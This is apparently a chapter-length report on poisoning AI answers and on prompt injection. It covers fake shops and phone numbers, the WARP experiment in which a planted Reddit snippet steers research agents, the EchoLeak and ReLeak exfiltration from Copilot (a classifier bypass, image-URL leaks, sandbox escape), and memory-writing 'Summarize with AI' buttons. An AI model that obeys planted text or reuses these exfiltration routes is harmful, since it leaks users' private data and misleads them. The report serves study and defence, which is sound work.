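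Chatbots also get web addresses wrong. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. According to Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages*, the chatbots gave the right address 66% of the time. Another 5% of the addresses belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses, and 29% were unregistered, unused or inactive. An attacker could register one of those addresses, put up a fake login page and wait for chatbots to send visitors, without planting any text for a model to find. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the method would work with any chatbot that makes up addresses.

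The most recent large test concerns online shops. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, and Gauge, an AI search analytics company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands. The questions included where best to buy a brand and whether it had regional websites. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi analysed 6,795 answers, 2,265 from each service. Sites that Podqi classed as risky appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

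Podqi checked 4,437 web domains and flagged 718 as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were inactive. An inactive domain may not be used to cheat anyone today, but somebody could buy it and open a fake shop there. About 9% of all answers included a risky site, counting those that only mentioned one or warned against it. Of these answers, 57% presented the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning, so roughly 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

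The results varied by question in a way that fits the idea of a data void. Answers about regional sites or international delivery were the worst, with 16% including risky sites. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) reports that small brands were more exposed than large ones, and that chatbots sometimes listed local websites for brands that have none. A shopper asking for a national store that doesn't exist is in the same position as someone asking for Swiggy's phone number. Perplexity described one wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and recommended it as a starting point for authentic goods.

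Podqi has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client. It also wrote the questions, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary shoppers see such sites. But a separate test by the firm Searchable, published in July 2026, gives some support. It used more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 of the answers containing web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, against 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT.

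Neither test shows that anyone poisoned an answer engine. As with the chatbot links to fake software sites, the engine may have found a shop that ranked well in ordinary search, or the model may have made up the address. An old domain may also still have links from when the brand owned it, and those links continue to lend it credibility after someone else buys it.

The case of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley shows how hard it is to prove poisoning. The retailer went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, but shoppers kept looking for its old website, and fraudsters built copies of it. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found two of these copies among the sources of a ChatGPT answer, and OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that people who ordered from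 fake shops of this kind lost money and exposed their payment details, and that researchers suspect "AI poisoning". But the fraudsters would have had reason to build the copies for search engines alone, so the copies don't prove that they were targeting AI answers.

### What the victim has to do

The victim of a planted phone number asks a question, calls the number in the answer, and gives money or card details to the person who picks up. These three steps are more familiar than the five that Storm-2561's victims had to take, and none involves software that a security program could inspect.

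The victim may also never open a page that the attacker wrote. In that case, checking web addresses doesn't help, and the browser can't warn about the site. Many engines link to their sources, and Google pointed to these links when it responded to the Podqi study. Germain doubts that they help much. He says that for some kinds of search, Google now sends as much as 70% less traffic to other websites, because people read the AI answer and stop there. Even those who follow a link sometimes can't find the information on the page.

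A fake shop requires one more step, because the shopper has to open the link and see the attacker's page before ordering and paying. With a false health claim, the user may not have to open or pay for anything. They ask whether a product has side effects, believe the answer and take the product.

### People harmed without asking anything

A planted accusation can harm someone who has never used a chatbot, if an employer, customer or neighbour asks one about them and believes the answer. The person may not find out, because the engine writes each answer for a single user. Germain asked real journalists for permission before putting them in his ranking, but someone who wanted to damage a colleague would not ask. Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* draws attention to this risk.

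Political propaganda can work in the same way. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread false stories through websites that posed as local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". In July 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading AI models repeated the operation's stories 31.75% of the time. Those models are long out of date. Such stories harm the people they are about as well as the readers they mislead.

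The law may treat these answers differently from search results. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects technology companies from liability for what their users post. Germain suggests that an AI company could be held responsible for a false answer because its own product writes the answer instead of showing someone else's page.

Firms that attackers impersonate, such as the VPN vendors, are also victims, and ZeroFox expects much of the customers' anger to fall on them. When the Dark Sourcery researchers contacted the security teams of affected companies, most replied that the matter was not theirs to deal with because nobody had broken into their systems. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. A firm that tries to clear its name has to get thousands of posts removed from sites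 it doesn't control, and Globes reports that AI engines can still pick up the false numbers from archived copies after the originals are gone.

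## An experiment: one edited Reddit page and the reports of research agents

The fake Emirates hotline shows that planted text can get into an AI answer, but not how often one piece of text succeeds. Measuring that requires knowing which pages the system retrieved each time, and the companies that run answer engines disclose little of this. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech therefore experimented on open-source systems, where they could record every search and alter the results. They call their attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

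The three systems are deep-research agents, a type of answer engine that runs many searches for each question and writes a long report with citations. STORM simulates conversations from several perspectives, Co-STORM has several AI agents discuss the topic, and OmniThink builds a branching map of the subject before writing. All three searched Google through the same service and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

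### Thirteen words in a search result

The test questions came from a list of 199 topics for which search engines tend to return community pages and a false answer could do harm. A model reworded each question ten times to imitate how different people might ask it. To limit costs, the researchers used a sample of 176 questions in 11 clusters, each on one topic, such as cancelling Xfinity internet service, finding Mexican food near Austin or choosing a dating app for divorced men over 50.

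For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini invented a product or business, wrote a paragraph promoting it and cut the paragraph to about 13 words. The sentence for the dating cluster described SilverPath, a nonexistent app, as the top one for divorced men over 50. It contained a planted claim but no instruction to the model.

A program called GeoStorm intercepted each agent's search results and inserted these sentences, which nobody had posted online. If a search returned the target page, GeoStorm added the sentence to the page's snippet, which was usually about 25 words long. If the search did not return the page, the agent never saw the sentence.

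When the researchers asked about dating apps, Co-STORM normally recommended real ones such as eHarmony and Hinge. After GeoStorm added the sentence to a Reddit thread's snippet, the report presented SilverPath as the top choice and cited the thread.

### Reaching people whose questions are unknown

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier attack on closed collections of documents. They added five false texts for each target question to a database of about 2.7 million texts, and the system gave their chosen false answer for 97% of the questions. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the system would retrieve the text, and the other part supported the false answer. The retrieval and generation conditions described in the previous section come from this paper.

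That attack requires choosing the questions in advance and writing texts for each one, so a hundred questions take 500 texts. The attacker also has to get the texts into the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia, if the collection draws on it, or having an insider add them to a company's database. Zhang and colleagues think few real attackers could do this and call the threat largely theoretical.

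WARP is meant for an attacker who doesn't know the user's question and can only add text to existing pages. It depends on pages that turn up for many related questions. Someone who wants to cancel Xfinity may ask for a phone number or type only three words, and the agent then writes further searches of its own. If the same Reddit thread keeps turning up, the attacker doesn't have to predict any of these searches. To find such a thread, the attacker can search Google for likely questions and note which pages recur.

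The researchers first ran all 176 questions without planting anything. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and most of them were on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. The overlap depended on the topic. STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages repeatedly for the Xfinity questions but only one for the questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results. STORM and Co-STORM also shared 37 recurring pages, so one edit could affect both.

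An attacker who edits an established page also benefits from its ranking and credibility, as Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of 34 studies. Filtering out newly created websites therefore doesn't stop the attack.

### From exposure to mention

The results can be split into retrieval and use of the planted text, as in the previous section. No report mentioned the invented product without exposure, so the overall chance of a mention is

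Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure].

When the researchers altered one page per question, exposure occurred in 60.6% of Co-STORM's runs, and 50.6% of the exposed runs produced a report that mentioned the product:

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

So about 31% of the reports mentioned it. The overall rates cover only runs to which the researchers assigned a target page, apparently fewer than the full 176. The table gives the results for all three agents, including a test with whole Reddit threads instead of snippets.

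| Altered text | Agent | Exposure | Page cited, if exposed | Product mentioned, if exposed | Product mentioned, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippets, three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 100% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 73.8% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
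| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Full threads, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 100% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 55.2% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 75.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Luo and colleagues write that 38% to 51% of reports cited the poisoned page, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, these figures are the rates at which exposed runs mentioned the product. Harold Triedman, one of the three researchers, told the podcast of the publication Indicator that success rates ranged from 20% to 40%. That range is close to the overall mention rates for one page, which are a better guide to how often readers would see the product.

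Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it was exposed to it because it adds every retrieved snippet to its notes without filtering. STORM sometimes left the page out but still mentioned the product most often. It retrieves more than twice as many pages per question as Co-STORM, which gives it more chances to encounter the altered page. OmniThink was the most resistant to the manipulation because it keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, and the planted sentence often wasn't among them.

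The reach of a single page is less clear. The researchers write in one passage that they altered the page that recurred most in the cluster, and in another that they chose the most frequent page "per query". If the target changed from question to question, the one-page results combine the effects of several pages. The target seems likely to have changed, because the researchers report that individual pages came up for at most 48% of a cluster's questions, which is below the exposure rates in the one-page test. The model that wrote the promotional text had also seen 80% of the questions in each cluster, so the results are weaker evidence about wordings that an attacker has not anticipated.

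On the Xfinity questions, the researchers tried planted texts shorter and longer than 13 words, and 13 was not a threshold. With about 8 words, the agents still cited the page in most exposed runs but mentioned the product in only 15% to 43% of them. With about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned it in every exposed run and STORM in 89%. An attacker could run similar trials cheaply, since Triedman put the cost at two cents per run, or a couple of hundred dollars for a large set of questions.

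The product also had to suit the topic. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service but were more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. STORM cited the altered page in 29% of the exposed cryptocurrency runs but never mentioned the coin.

### Whole threads and supplement questions

The snippet test makes the attack easier than a real one in one respect. The planted words made up about a third of the text the agent saw from the page, whereas a real attacker can add a comment to a thread but can't choose which words the search engine shows. The agents saw only snippets because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to download pages.

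For the full-thread test, the researchers added about 130 words of promotion to the end of complete archived discussions. The added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Because this test altered three pages, the three-page snippet test is the fairer comparison. Mentions after exposure were 9 to 12 percentage points lower for each agent than in that test. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the results with the one-page snippet test and find little change for Co-STORM.

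The attack still worked in a substantial minority of runs, even though the end of a thread is the worst position for the attacker. On Reddit, an attacker could use fake accounts to vote a comment up the page or reply to the most popular comment.

Another test used 460 questions about supplements. The researchers collected Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take substances with little formal evidence behind them, such as the peptide BPC-157, and a model rewrote each post as a question. There were 99 exposures and 46 mentions:

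99/460 × 46/99 ≈ 0.215 × 0.465 ≈ 0.100.

When exposure occurred, the attack worked nearly as often as it had against Co-STORM and STORM in the one-page test. But exposure was much rarer, so only one report in ten overall mentioned the product. An attacker who wanted more mentions here would gain more from reaching additional pages than from improving the sentence.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is to remove user-generated pages from the search results. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM again without any planted text. A model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The mean score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2.

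Blocking these sites barely lowered the reports' grades. The researchers think blocking does more harm than this suggests, because the grades mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes and may not reflect the loss of community knowledge, such as first-hand experience of a product or a local restaurant. This is plausible, but they did not measure the loss. Blocking these sites also does not protect against text planted elsewhere, like the scam phone numbers on hacked university websites.

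A more selective defence is to have a model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated how many extra model calls this would take but did not test how well it would work. Checking only user-generated pages would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls per question, an increase of 7% to 11%. Checking every retrieved page would add 33% to 61%. The researchers call this kind of screening "prohibitively expensive", which is hard to accept when only user-generated pages are checked.

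The researchers tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Some older attacks use text that a program has optimised for retrieval, which can read like gibberish and have a high perplexity. The planted text in this experiment came from a language model and was more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would discard real users' posts first. Removing low-perplexity text instead would not help much, because the best of the three measures scored only 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

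The third defence looks for changes in the finished report. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the poisoned report with a clean one on the same question. Co-STORM's pairs had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.723 for pairs of clean reports on different questions in the same cluster. The poisoned reports did not stand out because the planted product changed only a small part of the text. But two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions, so this baseline is easy to exceed. Outside an experiment, there would usually be no clean report to compare with.

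### Newer models and commercial products

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models vary widely in how easily planted claims mislead them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They planted pages among the search results and counted how often each model recommended the attacker's product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

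These averages cover several kinds of attack. When the attacker had one page that imitated an institution's, the rates ranged from 0% to 27.3%. A recommendation is harder to obtain than a mention, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for WARP. But they show that one cannot apply WARP's rates to a product without knowing which model it uses.

Chen and colleagues also found that several planted sources work better than one. In one type of attack on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three that seemed independent. In another type of attack, repeating the same source made little difference. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, by Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that ten newer agents were also worse at recognising false evidence when planted pages appeared to confirm one another. Warning the agents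 to be cautious made them check more, but they seldom abandoned a false claim they had already accepted.

Luo and colleagues simulated 3,520 research runs and found that ordinary promotional text almost never made the attacker's product the top recommendation. Text that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products did so in 16% to 28% of reports. One promotional sentence may therefore be enough to get a product mentioned but not ranked first.

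Zhang and colleagues ran the 176 questions on OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and examined the citations. They did not attack any commercial system, because they could not intercept these two systems' searches and considered it unethical to publish false text for them to find. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 out of 748). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in 19 reports.

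The researchers infer that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open-source agents. Its citations show that it relies on pages where an outsider could add text, but not how it would treat that text. OpenAI's low figure may understate its agent's exposure, because the agent may read user-generated pages without citing them. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* nevertheless presents the study as evidence about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

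Other evidence shows that commercial chatbots can repeat planted claims, but it doesn't show that one comment is enough. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The campaign used many pieces of text, which fits the finding that a false claim is more persuasive when sources appear to agree on it.

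The simulation also left out moderation. GeoStorm added the sentence whenever the target page appeared, but a Reddit moderator might delete a real comment before a search engine indexed it. The researchers did not measure how long such comments survive. False text can last a long time on other sites. One editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

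Moderators have little evidence to judge by when the text is a single sentence. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant recommendation looks much like a real one and that moderators can hardly forbid restaurant recommendations. Reddit replied that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

Some moderators have restricted whole subjects instead. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, accused companies selling peptides and hormone therapy of posting there to influence AI answers. The moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects, including those from people with genuine questions, and, according to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with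 fake posts*, moved the discussion to weekly threads.

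## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant leak data

Zhang and colleagues doubted that many attackers could add text to a closed collection of documents. A company mailbox is an exception, because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into it. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that one email from an outsider could make Microsoft's office assistant leak private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak and described it publicly on June 11, 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

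The assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a private agent built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching that person's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats and giving a language model whatever seems relevant (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but outsiders can write some of the text it searches, such as emails.

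*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, reports that Copilot could not send email on its own at the time. An order to forward a booking confirmation, like the one in the Palewing thread, would therefore have failed, so the researchers had to find another way to get the data out.

### From the email to the attacker's server

The email first had to pass a classifier, a model that Microsoft had trained to recognise and block planted instructions. It got through because the researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ordinary work email is full of requests to find, collect and send things, so a filter that blocked every such request would also block much of a company's legitimate email.

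Copilot then had to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, and fetch the passages closest to the question. A short email on one subject would come up only for questions on that subject, so the researchers wrote a long one, expecting Copilot to split it into separate passages. They presented each part as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in every part. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate. The attacker in the Reddit experiment looked for an existing page that already came up for many questions, rather than writing one.

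Once the email was in the model's context, it instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who opened that address would send the information to the attacker, because a web server can record every address that visitors request. In the first version of the attack, the employee had to click a link to the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers if they were written in the usual notation, but it missed a less common one.

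The researchers then replaced the link with an image. A browser loads images automatically, so displaying the answer would be enough to send the request. At first the browser blocked it, because Microsoft allowed the Copilot page to load images only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. One SharePoint service would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

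The email also included a request that its reader not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### What "zero-click" means

EchoLeak is called a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. It works only if the victim asks Copilot a question close enough to the email's topics for Copilot to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who will "at least occasionally invoke Copilot" during normal work.

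In Ravia's technical account, Copilot retrieves material in response to a user's question, but some accounts suggest that the email's arrival alone sets off the attack. In an interview for Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim Security's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones and said that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background and then follows the hidden instructions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft also rated the flaw as requiring no user interaction, which makes sense if asking Copilot a question counts as normal use of the product and not as a step in the attack.

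A later Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, did require the victim to click a link. The Next Web reports that in 2026 the security company Varonis found that an attacker could steal emails and files if the victim clicked a specially made link on a genuine microsoft.com address. EchoLeak needed only a question that the employee might have asked anyway, so training staff to distrust unexpected links could help against SearchLeak but not against EchoLeak.

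### The fix and the evidence of harm

Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the work that month. Gruss told Goldman that the fix was very slow for such a flaw, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of problem. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, which rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and describes it as fully mitigated.

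The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the less common link format and embedded images from outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside emails out of some answers. These changes would block the route the researchers used, but they do not enable the model to tell instructions from data. Gruss thinks a lasting solution needs either strict controls around the model or a design that separates instructions and data.

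No customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. In its statement, Microsoft did not explain how it had checked. Employees would have had little to report, since they would have seen at most a broken image. But in the final version of the attack, the stolen data had to pass through a Teams service that Microsoft runs, so Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for traces.

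Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It worked on a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it. Earlier flaws had also let planted instructions leak data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists similar problems in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products from April 2023 onwards. According to Ravia, those earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the attacker's text or were tightly limited in what they could leak.

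Criminals have since begun hiding instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found real examples. These are evidence that criminals have attempted such attacks, but not that they have succeeded in stealing data.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an agent is open to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send data out. Copilot had access to the employee's mailbox and files, read email from strangers, and could send data out through the image request. The theft requires all three conditions, but they do not guarantee it, because a filter may catch the email or the model may ignore it.

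If Copilot had ignored outside email when answering questions about the company's own affairs, the planted instructions would never have reached the model, and Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak would have failed "by design". But the assistant would then be unable to combine a customer's email with the company's notes on the same project. As a compromise, they propose using outside material only when the employee asks for it. Even then, an employee may save a stranger's document in a company folder, where the assistant could mistake it for internal material.

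An assistant with no access to private data can't leak any, even if it follows the planted instructions exactly, and a plain answer engine is roughly in that position. An office assistant is useful mainly because it can read private data, so companies tend to restrict its access instead of removing it, and those restrictions can fail. VentureBeat describes a bug that let Copilot read messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have prevented it.

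If the assistant cannot send anything out, the private data reaches only an employee who was allowed to see it. Willison notes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the ways data can leave. OpenAI released a more general version of this fix, Lockdown Mode, for ChatGPT in June 2026. As Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, it limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still change an answer, so the mode would not stop an assistant from passing on the false Palewing number.

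Several cases that Willison describes show how hard it is to find every route by which data can leave a system. Salesforce's Agentforce could load images only from approved sites, but the list included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own file service. Researchers made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

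In another case, ordinary Claude chat could not open web addresses it had made up, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them. The sequence of pages Claude opened spelled out the user's name, and the same method revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

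Users can also create the three conditions by connecting tools that are harmless on their own, such as one that reads email and another that opens web pages. An agentic browser signed in to someone's accounts may meet all three from the start.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. The first two match Willison's, but the third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally". The rule therefore also covers damage that involves no leak, such as an agent deleting files on an attacker's orders.

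### How much one message can expose

An EchoLeak email sent to one employee could affect only the conversations of people whose Copilot could read that mailbox, normally that employee alone. Ravia says that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and any emails or files that Copilot had fetched for it. One successful attack would therefore take what Copilot had gathered at that moment, not the whole mailbox. If later questions brought the email up again, it could take more. (Instructions stored in an assistant's memory would not have to be retrieved from the mailbox each time.)

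Over time, the attack could expose anything Copilot can read on the employee's behalf, which may be more than the employer intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* explains that outdated sharing settings, public links and overly large user groups often give staff access to documents not meant for them. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, says the designers of permission systems assumed that the effort of searching would deter curious people. An agent makes the search easy. An email to a junior employee could expose a plan meant only for directors.

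An attacker can widen the reach by sending the same email to many people. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of triggering a leak, then

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 200 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking data, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the attacker could expect around four leaks. The real chance for EchoLeak is unknown, and a mass mailing gives spam filters more copies to detect. But the attacker could have targeted more than one company. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Ravia says that no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack.

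A shared document can reach many people without a mass mailing, because an assistant may retrieve the same file for everyone who has access to it. Willison describes a related attack on the workplace program Notion, which Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025. Raghuram hid white text on a white background in a PDF. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarise the file, the agent put a confidential client list into a web request to the attacker's server. Any team member who asked for a summary could expose the team's data. The user had to ask about the planted file itself, whereas EchoLeak could work when the user asked about something else.

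### ReLeak and assistants that can act

On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they begin when an outsider sends an email that Copilot processes while handling an employee's normal request. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not carry out direct orders in the email, but instructions that looked like legitimate requests could mislead it.

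The first attack closely resembles EchoLeak. Copilot put private data into the address of an image, but the request reached the attacker's server through Microsoft's search engine Bing instead of Teams.

The other two used Copilot's ability to do more than write answers. In one, Copilot created a file containing a web address with private data in it and saved the file to the company's online storage. Microsoft's background systems then opened the address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that this worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The data could leak after the conversation had ended, and restrictions on what the employee's browser could load would not have stopped the leak, because Microsoft's servers made the request.

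In the third attack, Copilot ran a short program that sent the data straight to the attacker. Copilot runs such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox would block outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways around the block.

The researchers reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on September 17 and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers, and its researchers did not demonstrate all three attacks working together. ReLeak was the work of researchers testing a product, although Fadilpašić (2026) calls it a "campaign" in the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

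Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells protection against such attacks, but the three flaws support part of the criticism. Microsoft had blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but Copilot still read private files and strangers' emails together. Each new ability to create a file or run a program then gave planted instructions another possible way to leak data.

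A single attack may also expose more data when the assistant can act. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. A planted instruction could make it send a message containing an outside image, with data included in the image's address. When the user opened the message, the request for the image would send that data to the attacker. The data could include links for downloading files without a password from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Unlike ReLeak, this attack required the victim to open a message, but the attacker could then download entire files.

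## “Summarize with AI” buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants have a memory of facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. An outsider who gets a sentence into that memory can influence answers in conversations long afterward.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to promote themselves by changing what AI assistants remember, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies written for this purpose. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, not criminal groups.

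The figures don't show how common the practice is. The researchers would have missed any button whose link nobody emailed, and a link in an email doesn't prove that anyone clicked it. According to Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, hundreds of bloggers have started experimenting with AI buttons, though some of the buttons only do things like adjust a recipe to serve more people.

### From a button to a stored memory

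Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. Opening one starts a conversation with the prompt already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The prompt tells the assistant to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the prompts Microsoft found also contained advertising copy for the assistant to store, including product features and selling points.

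Microsoft demonstrated the technique with a fictional website, ProductivityHub. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots in which the full prompt is visible in the assistant's input box, but the assistant has already started to answer. Afterwards, the assistant's saved memories include an entry describing the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The site's instruction has been stored as a false statement about the user, which the model may rely on in later conversations.

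Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET. The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt had introduced the CiteMET method in June 2025. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) describes it as "SEO for AI memory" and offers a link generator and a website plugin. The post suggests that shops get customers to click before Black Friday, so that the customers' assistants already have the brand in memory when asked what to buy.

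The button's instruction has an advantage over one hidden in a web page or an email because the assistant receives it as the user's own message. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's text starts out in the instructions *I* rather than the data *D*, so even a model that separated the two perfectly could carry it out. The button fits Greshake and colleagues' category of user-driven delivery, except that the user clicks instead of copying and pasting. *CiteMET Method Part 2* (Yesilyurt, 2025) reports a test in which ChatGPT did not follow instructions on a page it had fetched, which suggests why a marketer would prefer the button.

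### One user's assistant, not a public answer

Suppose an airline called Palewing puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its travel blog. A reader clicks it and, a month later, asks the assistant which airline to take to Lisbon. The assistant may favour Palewing because of the memory the button stored, and its answer would look just like one from a poisoned answer engine. But that memory would not affect the answer given to a colleague who asks the same question and never clicked the button.

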